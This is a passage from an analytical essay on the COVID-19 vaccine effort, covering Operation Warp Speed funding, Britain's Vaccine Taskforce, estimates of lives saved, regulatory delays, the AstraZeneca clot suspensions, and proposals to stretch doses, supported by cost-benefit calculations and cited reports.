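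This history is mixed evidence about how well societies handle catastrophic risk. Public money paid for much of the work. The Defense Department's research agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million for mRNA research in 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). But Karikó's university had demoted her in 1995 after she failed to win grants for her mRNA work. Nobody had finished a vaccine against SARS or MERS, because there was little market for one once the outbreaks faded.

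### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defense departments. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, and General Gustave Perna led it. Their goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials looked for vaccines that could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020 and, by mid-2021, have trial results and more than 100 million doses produced. They chose six, using three technologies.

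| Company | Technology | First production contract, for 100 million doses | FDA authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020, $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020, $1.2 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Adenovirus | August 2020, $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Adenovirus | October 2020, $1.2 billion | Never |
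| Novavax | Protein | July 2020, $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | July 2020, $1.8 billion | Never |

The adenovirus vaccines use a harmless virus to carry DNA instructions for the spike into cells. Protein vaccines contain the spike itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Companies had made protein vaccines for years, including ones against hepatitis B. The other two technologies were less proven but quicker to adapt. Officials wanted some of each in case one technology proved unsafe, ineffective or hard to manufacture.

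A company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production. Under Operation Warp Speed, the government paid five of the six companies as they met manufacturing targets, whether or not the FDA had authorized their vaccines. This is called at-risk manufacturing because taxpayers would bear much of the loss if a vaccine failed. Moderna, for example, received a $430 million award in April 2020, mainly for trials and development. Its August contract set a price of $12.25 a dose, with $3 more if the vaccine won authorization by the end of January 2021, which it did. The government had the option to buy up to 400 million more doses and could cancel the contract if the vaccine failed.

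By November 2020 the government had awarded the six companies about $12.8 billion, partly to buy 600 million doses. GAO counted at least $20 billion in commitments by March 2021, some of it for tracking and distributing doses.

Companies sped up the trials by overlapping steps they would usually take in order. Moderna began phase 2 in May, before it had published its phase 1 results. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials or relied on safety data from other vaccines made with the same technology. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several versions at once and announced their choice on 27 July, the day their phase 3 trial began. Every company still checked safety and antibody responses in a small group before starting a large trial. In the final analyses, 8 of the 170 people who fell ill with COVID-19 in the Pfizer trial had received the vaccine, as had 11 of the 196 in Moderna's.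 The vaccine and placebo groups in each trial were about the same size, so these counts give efficacies of 95% and 94%.

The military mostly helped with supplies and construction. Manufacturers waited four to twelve weeks for materials that had once shipped within a week. By December 2020 officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government have its orders filled first. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and officials asked for 16 defense staff to work as quality inspectors at two plants that could not hire enough people. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians needed to install equipment.

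### Pfizer's part in the programme

Pfizer, which made the first vaccine to be authorized, took no development money from Operation Warp Speed and paid for its own trials and factories. The government owed it nothing until the FDA had authorized the vaccine and the doses had arrived. This independence let Pfizer keep federal officials out of its plants. Pfizer also refused a clause that the other five companies accepted, which let the government have another company make a vaccine if its original maker abandoned it.

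Without Operation Warp Speed, Americans would probably still have had Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, but they would have had far fewer doses that winter and no fallback if it had failed. Critics of the programme cite Pfizer as evidence that the vaccines would have come anyway. Pfizer could afford the risk because it was one of the largest drug companies in the world, but even Pfizer had a guaranteed American buyer, at $19.50 a dose, before its phase 3 trial began. By early 2021 it also had priority ratings for its supplies. Its partner BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. Moderna had never sold a product and needed government money far more.

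### Why pay for six vaccines?

Three of the six companies had no authorized vaccine in the United States when all adults became eligible in April 2021. That isn't evidence of waste if we judge the funding decisions by what was known when they were made.

In April 2020 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the pandemic would cost the world economy about $9 trillion over two years, or $375 billion a month. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its share was around $90 billion a month. A vaccine would not recover all of that at once, so the calculation here assumes that each month of delay costs the country $50 billion, and it leaves out deaths. If every vaccine in the portfolio fails, the country waits another six months and loses $300 billion.

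Now suppose that each vaccine independently has a 40% chance of success. The sixth makes a difference only if the first five fail and it succeeds, which has a probability of 0.6^5 × 0.4, or 3.1%. It is therefore worth 3.1% of $300 billion, or $9.3 billion. The six real vaccines cost an average of about $2.1 billion each.

It is too optimistic to assume that the vaccines' chances of success were independent, since all six targeted the spike protein. The right-hand columns of the table are based on a 20% chance that no spike vaccine works. Otherwise, each vaccine has a 50% chance of working, so the overall chance for any one vaccine is still 40%.

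| Number of vaccines | At least one works, independent risks | Value of the last one added | At least one works, shared risk | Value of the last one added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $120 billion | 40% | $120 billion |
| 2 | 64% | $72 billion | 60% | $60 billion |
| 4 | 87% | $26 billion | 75% | $15 billion |
| 6 | 95% | $9.3 billion | 79% | $3.8 billion |
| 7 | 97% | $5.6 billion | 79% | $1.9 billion |

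With the shared risk included, a sixth vaccine is worth buying, but a seventh falls just short. The exact number means little because the probabilities are invented, and counting deaths would justify buying more. The same reasoning supports at-risk manufacturing, which means making doses before trial results are in. If waiting for the results would delay doses by three months, at a cost of $150 billion, spending $2.1 billion early is worthwhile as long as the vaccine has more than a 1.4% chance of success.

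Vaccines can also share manufacturing risks. Janssen and AstraZeneca both relied on a plant in Baltimore run by Emergent BioSolutions. In early 2021 the plant contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses.

Companies would not have made these investments alone, because most of the benefit of speed goes to other people. A two-dose course of Pfizer's vaccine cost the government $39, and Pfizer would have earned the same $39 by delivering it three months later. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, sum up their argument as "Capacity equals speed". Slides for the paper (2021) put the pandemic's monthly toll early that year at about 300,000 deaths and $500 billion of lost output. This could have been what Yudkowsky calls an inadequate equilibrium, since every company would have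 been sensible to wait. Governments could end it because, as the buyers, they could pay for early production.

### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, a month before Operation Warp Speed, and Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, soon took charge. By the end of the year the taskforce had arranged to buy more than 350 million doses of seven vaccines for a population of 67 million. One of them, from the French company Valneva, contained killed virus, a technology the Americans had not funded. The government cancelled that order in 2021. The National Audit Office reported in December 2020 that the whole British vaccine programme could cost up to £11.7 billion.

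Like the Americans, the British bought several types of vaccine and paid before the trials had finished. But Britain had fewer vaccine factories, and its main advantages were in research and delivery. Oxford University designed the AstraZeneca vaccine using a method it had already tried against MERS. Hundreds of thousands of people joined a national register of trial volunteers.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on vaccines in April 2026. In the *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, its chair credited existing research networks, the taskforce, the regulator and the government's willingness to fund vaccines at risk. Starmer (2026), responding as prime minister, also credited the universal health system, which could reach the whole population. Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* reported that health workers gave about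 132 million vaccinations in 2021. The inquiry also found that the scheme for compensating people seriously harmed by the vaccines needed urgent reform.

The European Union signed its contract with Pfizer in November 2020, four months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. By the end of March 2021 nearly half of Britons had received a first dose, compared with roughly one in eight people in the EU. Britain's decision to delay second doses explains part of the gap. The Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *Why States should invest in vaccine capacity* notes the irony that two countries known for their faith in free markets had pulled ahead because their governments intervened boldly.

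### How many lives did the vaccines save?

The best-known estimate, from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), is that vaccines prevented 14.4 to 19.8 million deaths in the year to 8 December 2021. For each of 185 countries, the researchers inferred how fast the virus had been spreading from the number of deaths and the number of people vaccinated. They then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. The lower figure is based on officially reported deaths. Many countries miss a large share of their COVID-19 deaths, so the higher figure is based on excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without a pandemic. About four-fifths of the benefit came from protecting vaccinated people directly, and the rest came from slower spread and less crowded hospitals.

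The method assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, which is almost certainly wrong. In 2020 people stayed at home when cases rose, and countries that reopened in 2021 did so because they had vaccines. Without them, longer restrictions would have prevented some of the 19.8 million deaths but severely disrupted schools, work and ordinary life. Watson and colleagues say they made no adjustment for this, so their range of 19.1 to 20.4 million leaves out this uncertainty and is too narrow.

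John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues arrived at a much lower figure in 2025. They estimated that vaccines had prevented about 2.5 million deaths by October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to HealthDay's *Study Estimates COVID-19 Vaccinations Prevented More Than 2.5 Million Deaths* (2025). Instead of simulating an epidemic, they in effect calculated, for each age group,

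deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would be infected × risk of death if infected × protection from the vaccine

This counts only direct protection. The team also assumed that infections were less deadly and vaccines less protective than Watson's group did. Because the formula multiplies its terms, moderate disagreements compound, and halving three terms produces an eightfold difference.

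Other studies suggest that 2.5 million is too low. *Estimated number of lives directly saved by COVID-19 vaccination programs* (WHO European Respiratory Surveillance Network, 2024) also counted only direct protection and found about 1.4 million lives saved in the WHO's European region, which has about an eighth of the world's people. Europe's population is old, but the region is unlikely to account for more than half of the lives saved worldwide. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimated that vaccination averted more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. The true global figure is probably several million and could be above ten million.

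The disagreement over how many lives the vaccines saved hardly matters on Yudkowsky's measure of price per life. Ioannidis's team found one death averted for every 5,400 doses, which at Pfizer's first American price comes to about $105,000 per life. The higher of Watson's estimates implies one for every 280 doses, or about $5,500 per life. Neither figure includes the cost of giving the injections, but both are far below the American regulators' benchmark of about $10 million per life. Who gets the doses matters much more, since Ioannidis's team attributed less than 0.1% of the lives saved to vaccinating people under 30.

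### Was there enough capacity?

Alex Tabarrok, an economist who worked with Castillo, had advised governments to buy much more vaccine capacity than they did. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), he wrote that governments had spent trillions on economic support and perhaps $20 billion on vaccines. The team valued the world's 2021 capacity, conservatively put at three billion courses, at $17.4 trillion. The third billion courses accounted for $2.4 trillion of that, or $2,400 a course. They thought further capacity early in 2021 would be worth $600 to $1,000 a course, many times what governments were paying.

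These economists were evaluating their own advice to governments, and their figures depend on how much of the economic damage a vaccine could undo. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to reverse the conclusion. It is less clear whether money could have bought the extra capacity. In early 2021 factories were short of raw materials and trained staff, and officials told GAO that priority orders for COVID-19 vaccines were starting to crowd out other medicines, including flu vaccine. More orders then would partly have moved supplies from one product to another. In the spring of 2020, governments still had time to pay for more materials and training as well as more factories, so the criticism applies best to that period.

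Supply fell short at first. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses in the United States, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to provide by the end of March. Output then tripled, from an average of 8 million doses a week before mid-February to 24 million a week between 22 February and 29 March.

### The slow first weeks of vaccination

American officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million received a dose. Many doses were sitting in freezers, so slow production was not the only cause. State and local officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. Federal planners had dealt mainly with the states, so some of the local health departments that would run the clinics had not taken part in the planning exercises. When the health secretary recommended on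 12 January that vaccination be opened to everyone over 65, some local officials had no plans for this.

Before vaccinations began, the CDC had made about $340 million available to states and other authorities for preparation, less than 2% of the $20 billion the government committed to the wider effort. It was due to award $140 million of this on 15 December, the day after the first injections. In September, auditors had asked for a clear national distribution plan. They had also reported after the 2009 influenza pandemic that the government lost credibility when vaccine arrived later than the public expected. The weak preparation for distribution was a known problem and cheap to address, so it counts more clearly against the adequacy of the response than the shortage of factories does. But the problem was short-lived. By 27 March, health workers had given about 148 million of the 181 million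 doses delivered.

### COVAX and the poorest countries

COVAX was an international scheme, led by the WHO and two vaccine organisations, to buy vaccines jointly and share them among countries. It aimed to cover 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and the WHO set a target of 40% for every country. On 8 December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries.

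COVAX was still raising money while rich countries were signing contracts, and it depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, whose exports India restricted in the spring of 2021. Some companies also failed to deliver promised doses, and some of those that arrived were close to their expiry date. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 157,000 more people would have lived if every country in the scheme had reached 20% coverage, and about 599,000 if every country had reached 40%.

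The first figure is less than 1% of the 19.8 million deaths averted, partly because the poorest countries have young populations. It may also be too low, because the model multiplied each country's actual vaccinations by a constant, so a country that received its doses late in 2021 still received them late. Earlier deliveries would have saved more people.

Governments understandably vaccinated their own elderly citizens first, but they had less excuse for holding doses they could not use. In March 2021 the United States was storing millions of doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which the FDA had not authorized. It lent about 4 million doses to Mexico and Canada that month, and in late April promised to share up to 60 million once they passed quality checks.

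### Normal procedure or an exception to it?

One interpretation of Operation Warp Speed is that American institutions worked. The companies kept to the usual stages of testing, and GAO concluded that development "generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations". The FDA reviewed the results before anyone outside a trial could be vaccinated. Another interpretation is that the programme succeeded because officials set normal procedure aside, which reflects poorly on that procedure.

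Both readings are partly right, because the procedures that officials set aside existed mostly for financial reasons. Two companies told auditors that they usually run trials one after another partly to limit financial risk, since each phase is expensive and shows whether the next is worth funding. Much of the usual delay therefore protects investors, and a government that takes on their risk can remove that delay without lowering the standard of evidence.

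Operation Warp Speed officials worked within existing law. They committed about $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion through "other transaction agreements", which Congress had created so that agencies could negotiate outside the normal contracting rules. The Defense Production Act and emergency use authorization were also exceptions that Congress had written in advance. The FDA had similar freedom over testing in February 2020 but did not use it for weeks. A small group in charge of making the vaccines had money, the authority to direct several departments and a measurable goal. Nobody had all three for testing or for administering the vaccines.

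American, British, German, Chinese and Russian teams all produced vaccines within about a year, so civilization as a whole, and not only one government, deserves credit for the speed. It also deserves blame for the failure to supply poor countries, which was just as widespread.

The U.S. government dropped the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021, and the health department took sole charge of the program at the start of 2022. HSToday reported that GAO said it was unclear whether the department was ready to take over the military's work. In 2025 the department cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects.

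## The authorization and suspension of vaccines

Three regulators reviewed and authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine at the end of 2020, the last of them 20 days after the first. COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day in both Europe and the United States that winter. The following spring, many European governments suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine because of a rare side effect. Critics say that both the wait and the suspensions caused more deaths than they prevented.

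### Three reviews of one vaccine

Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first efficacy result on 9 November 2020.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request or application | 17 November | 20 November | 1 December |
| Authorization | 1 December | 11 December | 21 December |
| Days from result to authorization | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| First public vaccinations | 8 December | 14 December | 27 December |

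Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was fastest partly because it started early. *Witness Statement of Dame June Munro Raine CBE* (Raine, 2025), by the agency's chief executive, describes a rolling review, in which assessors read data as the company produces them instead of waiting for a complete file. The agency's laboratories test batches of vaccine before release, and they began discussing those tests with Pfizer in May or June, before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work. In one case, preparations that normally take six to twelve months took them less than two weeks. They certified a batch on the day of authorization. Experts for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) found that the rolling review did not compromise safety or efficacy.

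FDA staff reanalysed the records of individual volunteers, published their findings and presented them to outside advisers at a public meeting on 10 December. The advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, and the FDA authorized the vaccine the next day. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was also running a rolling review, but it was working towards a conditional marketing authorization, a fuller licence than Britain's temporary permission. It had planned to decide by 29 December but moved its meeting forward under pressure from governments. EU law allowed any member state to issue its own temporary permission, as Britain, which still followed EU medicines law, had done, but the member states preferred to start together.

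American officials had enough doses for 3.2 million people. If vaccinating 10,000 people one day sooner saves one life, as Patrick McKenzie assumes, each day of delay led to about 320 deaths, and the ten days between the British and American decisions led to about 3,200. The real number was probably smaller, because states were barely ready to vaccinate on 14 December and some of the doses would have stayed in freezers until they were. A public meeting is a reasonable safeguard for a new kind of vaccine, but the FDA could have held it sooner. The agency's reviews also did not get much faster with practice. It took 18 days to decide on Moderna's application and 23 days to decide on Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021.

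### The two-month rule

The FDA had influenced the timetable before Pfizer applied. On 6 October it published guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. The FDA also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, according to GBH's *FDA releases long awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). The White House had held up the guidance for weeks because it made authorization before the 3 November election very unlikely. Roll Call reported that President Trump called the guidance "just another political hit job".

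In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, FDA vaccine officials Krause and Gruber (2020) defended the two-month follow-up rule. They argued that side effects plausibly caused by a vaccine usually begin within six weeks, so two months would reveal most of the common ones. A trial that stopped earlier might also measure immunity that soon faded. Some outside advisers wanted a longer wait. RAPS's *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions* quotes one who asked whether two months was "a little short", since the WHO recommended three.

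Pfizer's trial began on 27 July with two doses three weeks apart, and half of the volunteers did not reach two months after their second dose until mid-November. The rule therefore delayed the application by at most eleven days after the efficacy result. It may also have delayed the result itself, because Pfizer and BioNTech had little reason to hurry when they could not apply before mid-November. In late October they stopped testing volunteers' swabs while they discussed with the FDA whether to drop an early analysis planned for 32 cases. When they resumed the day after the election, they found that they already had 94 cases.

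Eleven days for 3.2 million people comes to about 3,500 lives on McKenzie's assumption. The FDA defended the rule mainly on the grounds of public confidence, which it had good reason to worry about. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they would probably or definitely get a vaccine had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September. It had risen to 60% by late November, but the election and the trial results had come in between, so the rule may have had little to do with the increase.

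Even a small effect on confidence would have justified the delay. If the two-month rule persuaded 1% of American adults, about 2.6 million people, to be vaccinated two weeks sooner than they otherwise would have been, it gained as many days of protection as it lost. The people first in line were at much higher risk, but even if their risk was ten times the average, the same 1% would only have had to be vaccinated four or five months sooner to make up for the delay, and many hesitant people waited longer than that. The rule was defensible at the time, and critics have a better case against the three weeks of review that followed.

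### AstraZeneca in the United States

Britain authorized the AstraZeneca vaccine on 30 December 2020 and the EU on 29 January 2021, but the United States never did. The average efficacy of about 70% in early trials combined 62% among people who received two full doses with 90% among a smaller group who received a half dose first because of a measuring error. The FDA wanted results from a larger American trial.

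The American trial of AstraZeneca's vaccine lost more than six weeks. In early September 2020 a British volunteer developed inflammation of the spinal cord, and AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide. British advisers reviewed the case on 10 and 11 September and let the British trial restart, but the FDA did not let the American one resume until 23 October. AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 79% on 22 March 2021, and corrected it to 76% three days later after the trial's independent monitors complained that the first figure was out of date. By then Americans expected to have enough of the other vaccines, and the company never applied for American authorization.

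The economist Alex Tabarrok has long argued that the FDA should accept the decisions of trusted foreign regulators. Doing so would have given Americans another vaccine in January, when supply was shortest. But there were legitimate doubts about the early data, and regulators in several European countries at first limited the vaccine to younger adults because few older people had been in the trials.

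The government's stockpiling of doses in the meantime is much harder to defend. According to the New York Times, about 30 million doses were sitting in an Ohio plant in March 2021. They could save more than 5,000 lives even on the lowest estimate of the vaccines' effect, which is one death averted for every 5,400 doses. A delay of a few months would have lost only part of that benefit, but it gained almost nothing except insurance against problems with the other vaccines.

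### The clots and the suspensions of March 2021

In rare cases, the AstraZeneca vaccine triggers antibodies that activate platelets, the blood cells that form clots. Patients develop clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and their platelet counts fall, so they may also bleed.

The MHRA identified its first three reports in February 2021. On 11 March, Denmark stopped using the vaccine after a 60-year-old woman died. By 16 March, 17 EU states had suspended it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. German officials had counted seven brain clots among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when they would have expected about one. On 18 March, the EMA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed within days.

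The estimated rate rose as doctors learned what to look for. Raine reports that the MHRA knew of five British cases among 11 million people in mid-March. By the end of the month it had 79 reports, 19 of them fatal, or about 4 per million. In late 2022 it put the overall rate at 16 per million first doses, with 22 for people under 50 and 11 for older people. At the overall rate, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have an average of 0.3 cases, so longer follow-up before authorization would almost certainly not have revealed the problem.

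In April 2021 the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to communicate risk, worked with the MHRA to compare the clots with the intensive-care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. The figures are per 100,000 people vaccinated.

| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented at British infection levels of March 2021 | Admissions prevented at the winter peak |
|---|---|---|---|
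| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

On 7 April British advisers recommended that healthy people under 30 receive an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine where possible, and a month later they raised the age to 40. Britain never stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine for older people.

The week-long suspensions probably caused more deaths than they prevented. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, report that about 5 million people in the European Economic Area had received the vaccine by 10 March, or roughly a million a week. On McKenzie's assumption, delaying a million vaccinations by a week would cause 700 deaths. That is surely too high here, because many recipients were teachers and other working-age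 adults, but even a tenth of it would be 70 deaths. Vaccinating the same million people would have caused about 16 clots and three deaths, and the pause mostly postponed these. Davide Faranda and colleagues reached the same conclusion in rough projections for France and Italy, even under pessimistic assumptions about the clots.

These figures rely partly on hindsight, since in mid-March nobody knew how many cases doctors had missed. Governments could also argue that the alarm taught doctors to recognise the condition. *FcγRIIa-dependent platelet activation identified in COVID-19 vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia* reports that in Australia, where health officials taught doctors and the public about the symptoms and treatment, the death rate among patients fell from 50% to 5 or 6%. But officials could warn people without stopping vaccination, as Britain did on 18 March, when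 the MHRA told anyone with a headache lasting more than four days after the injection to see a doctor. The general suspensions therefore look like a mistake even by the standards of the time, though not a large one for countries that resumed within a week.

### Denmark's decision

Denmark did not resume using the AstraZeneca vaccine. In April the Danish Health Authority explained in *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* that the epidemic was under control and other vaccines were available. UNB reported that the Authority's head, Søren Brostrøm, said he "would not hesitate to use the vaccine" in a violent third wave. The decision delayed the national programme by about three weeks, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine*.

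Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the vaccine was far safer than going without one. But Danes were choosing between AstraZeneca now and another vaccine a few weeks later. Counting only deaths, waiting is safer when a person's chance of infection during the wait is below

(clot rate × share of clots that kill) ÷ (risk of death if infected × protection from the vaccine)

For Danes under about 40, waiting was safer than taking the AstraZeneca vaccine. At 45 the risks were about equal, and for people in their sixties waiting was more than ten times as dangerous as the vaccine. These estimates assume that the vaccine gives 80% protection, and they use the later British clot rates and a death rate of about 18% among patients with these clots. COVID-19 killed roughly 0.01% of infected people aged 25, 0.12% of those aged 45 and 1.4% of those aged 65. Waiting was therefore more dangerous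 than vaccination if the chance of infection during the wait was above about 5% at age 25, 0.4% at 45 or 0.02% at 65. Denmark was recording some 650 cases a day, so about 0.25% of its people would test positive in three weeks. Danish officials estimated a higher clot rate of about 1 in 40,000, but that would not change the answer for older people.

*Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, a French modelling study, gave a similar result for a country with other vaccines available. The benefits clearly exceeded the risks from age 55, while for young adults the risks were at least as large as the benefits. Denmark's reasoning was therefore sound for most of the people still waiting, but it was a mistake to apply it to everyone. Denmark could have kept the vaccine for people aged 65 and over, as Finland and Sweden did, although it had already vaccinated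 most of its oldest residents, which limited the harm.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which uses a similar technology. Among about 6.8 million recipients, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed the same kind of clot, and one had died. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another.

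Pfizer and Moderna were supplying more than 90% of American doses, so the pause delayed few people. It did more harm to clinics serving homeless people and remote areas, which wanted a single-dose vaccine because they could not easily bring patients back for a second dose. Denmark dropped the vaccine in May, for the same reasons as before.

### Did visible caution protect trust?

Officials defended the pauses by saying that people trust a system that visibly investigates problems. Critics predicted that the pauses would frighten people away from vaccination. The evidence gives neither side much support.

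Confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine fell. Jain and Lorgelly cite a mid-March YouGov poll in which people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call it unsafe than safe. Confidence in vaccination in general suffered less. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* reports that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension, but that the effect was mostly short-lived.

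Jain and Lorgelly compared uptake in 19 European countries that paused the vaccine with uptake in nine that did not. First-dose uptake ended up about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the reported p-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect that mattered. The comparison may also have hidden some of the pauses' effect, because people in the other nine countries had read about the suspensions too, and because while doses were scarce, a willing person could take the place of someone who had been deterred.

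In late April, after the Johnson & Johnson pause, KFF found that 46% of American adults were confident in that vaccine's safety, compared with 69% for each of the other two. The share who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible did not fall. Daily vaccinations peaked in the week of the pause and then declined. Some critics blamed the pause, but most eager adults had already had a dose by then.

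The best evidence for openness comes from experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Frank information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities, while vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing. This supports telling people about side effects promptly, but it does not show that a government must also stop vaccinating while it investigates.

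### Who gets the blame

Many economists share Yudkowsky's view that regulators are blamed for harmful approvals but seldom for delays, since the victims of a delay are usually known only through statistical estimates. Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, received a presidential medal in 1962 for refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but officials receive no comparable recognition for approving a good drug a month early.

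The spread of the suspensions fits this account. Once Germany and France had suspended the vaccine, any minister who kept it in use risked being blamed for the next death. The head of Italy's medicines agency, Nicola Magrini, told a newspaper at the time that the vaccine was safe and the decision to suspend it was political.

Other events fit less well. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020 on very weak evidence, under pressure from the White House, and revoked the authorization in June. In the clot affair, the drug regulators kept the AstraZeneca vaccine authorized. As Raine points out, national health authorities, which were also responsible for controlling the epidemic, decided to suspend it. The MHRA was legally required to judge each vaccine on its own, while a health authority could consider whether a better one was available.

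Fear of blame probably explains the hurried suspensions better than it explains the pace of the reviews, which depended more on each regulator's procedures. It may also help explain why doses sat idle in Ohio. American officials would have had to answer to voters for a shortage at home, but not for deaths in countries that could have used the vaccine sooner.

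## Proposals to stretch scarce vaccine doses

In the first months of 2021, even rich countries had far too little vaccine, and new factories would take months to help. Some economists and epidemiologists proposed protecting more people with the same supply, an approach called dose-sparing. One way was to give as many people as possible a first dose and delay the second, which supporters called "first doses first". The other was fractional dosing, or putting less vaccine into each injection. Both departed from the regimens tested in the phase 3 trials.

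### One dose or two?

Suppose a country has 100 million doses of a vaccine that is 80% effective after one dose and 95% effective after two. If 100 million people get one dose each, the total protection equals that of 80 million fully protected people. If 50 million people get two doses each, it equals that of 47.5 million. In general,

protection from single doses = doses × one-dose efficacy

protection from double doses = (doses ÷ 2) × two-dose efficacy

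so single doses do more good whenever one-dose efficacy is above half of two-dose efficacy. Here the break-even point is 47.5%.

This calculation assumes everyone is equally at risk, but most countries vaccinated the oldest first, so a second dose would go to someone in more danger than the next person in the queue. The second dose adds 15 percentage points of protection, while a first dose gives the next person 80. The first dose prevents more deaths unless the person already vaccinated is more than 80 ÷ 15, or about 5.3, times as likely to die. COVID-19's fatality rate rises about twelvefold with every 20 years of age. On these figures, a first dose for a 67-year-old does roughly as much good as a second dose for an 80-year-old. But if one dose were only 50% effective, that threshold would fall to about 1.1, and the second dose would prevent more deaths even if the person already vaccinated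 were only a year older.

The calculation also leaves out transmission and time. Nobody proposed abolishing second doses, so much depended on how well the first dose's protection lasted until the second. It also depends on supply being the bottleneck. In mid-January 2021, Reason reported that the United States had used about 11 million of the more than 30 million doses it had shipped.

Estimates of one-dose efficacy varied widely. Between the first and second doses of Pfizer's trial, 39 people in the vaccine group fell ill, compared with 82 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 52%, barely above break-even. But the vaccine needs ten days or more to start working, and many of the 39 fell ill before then. Excluding the first two weeks raises the estimate to 92.6%, and Moderna's is 92.1%, according to *Shooting at a Moving Target*. Pfizer's higher figure covers little more than a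 week, because volunteers then had their second dose.

Alex Tabarrok saw this pattern on 8 December 2020, when the FDA released its review of the trial. He later put first-dose efficacy at about 80% (Tabarrok, 2024). American officials were then holding back one dose for every dose they shipped. Marginal Revolution's *Double the Inoculated Population with One Dose* (2020) called such a reserve "deadly cautious" and noted that the epidemiologist Michael Mina, who wrote with Zeynep Tufekci in the New York Times, was making a similar case.

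Most experts were unconvinced by the idea of stretching doses. PJ Media's *When Attitudes Shift Overnight* (2021) quotes the broadcaster Tim Harford, who put the idea to guests on his BBC programme in mid-December. They rejected it, but it became British policy two weeks later.

### Britain's twelve-week interval

Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) had discussed the idea before Tabarrok's post. Whitty (2025), England's chief medical officer, reproduced its minutes in his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. On 30 November members saw modelling that suggested a longer interval between doses would prevent more deaths if the first dose worked well. They still chose 28 days because they were worried about missed second doses. The minutes also mention "the potential legal implication" of advising a schedule that the regulator had not authorized. Members agreed to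 reconsider if the epidemic changed.

The advice on the interval between doses changed within three weeks, as the more transmissible Alpha variant spread across the country. On 22 December Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, asked the medicines regulator, the MHRA, to consider a longer interval. The same day, the JCVI supported an interval of up to 12 weeks for both the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines.

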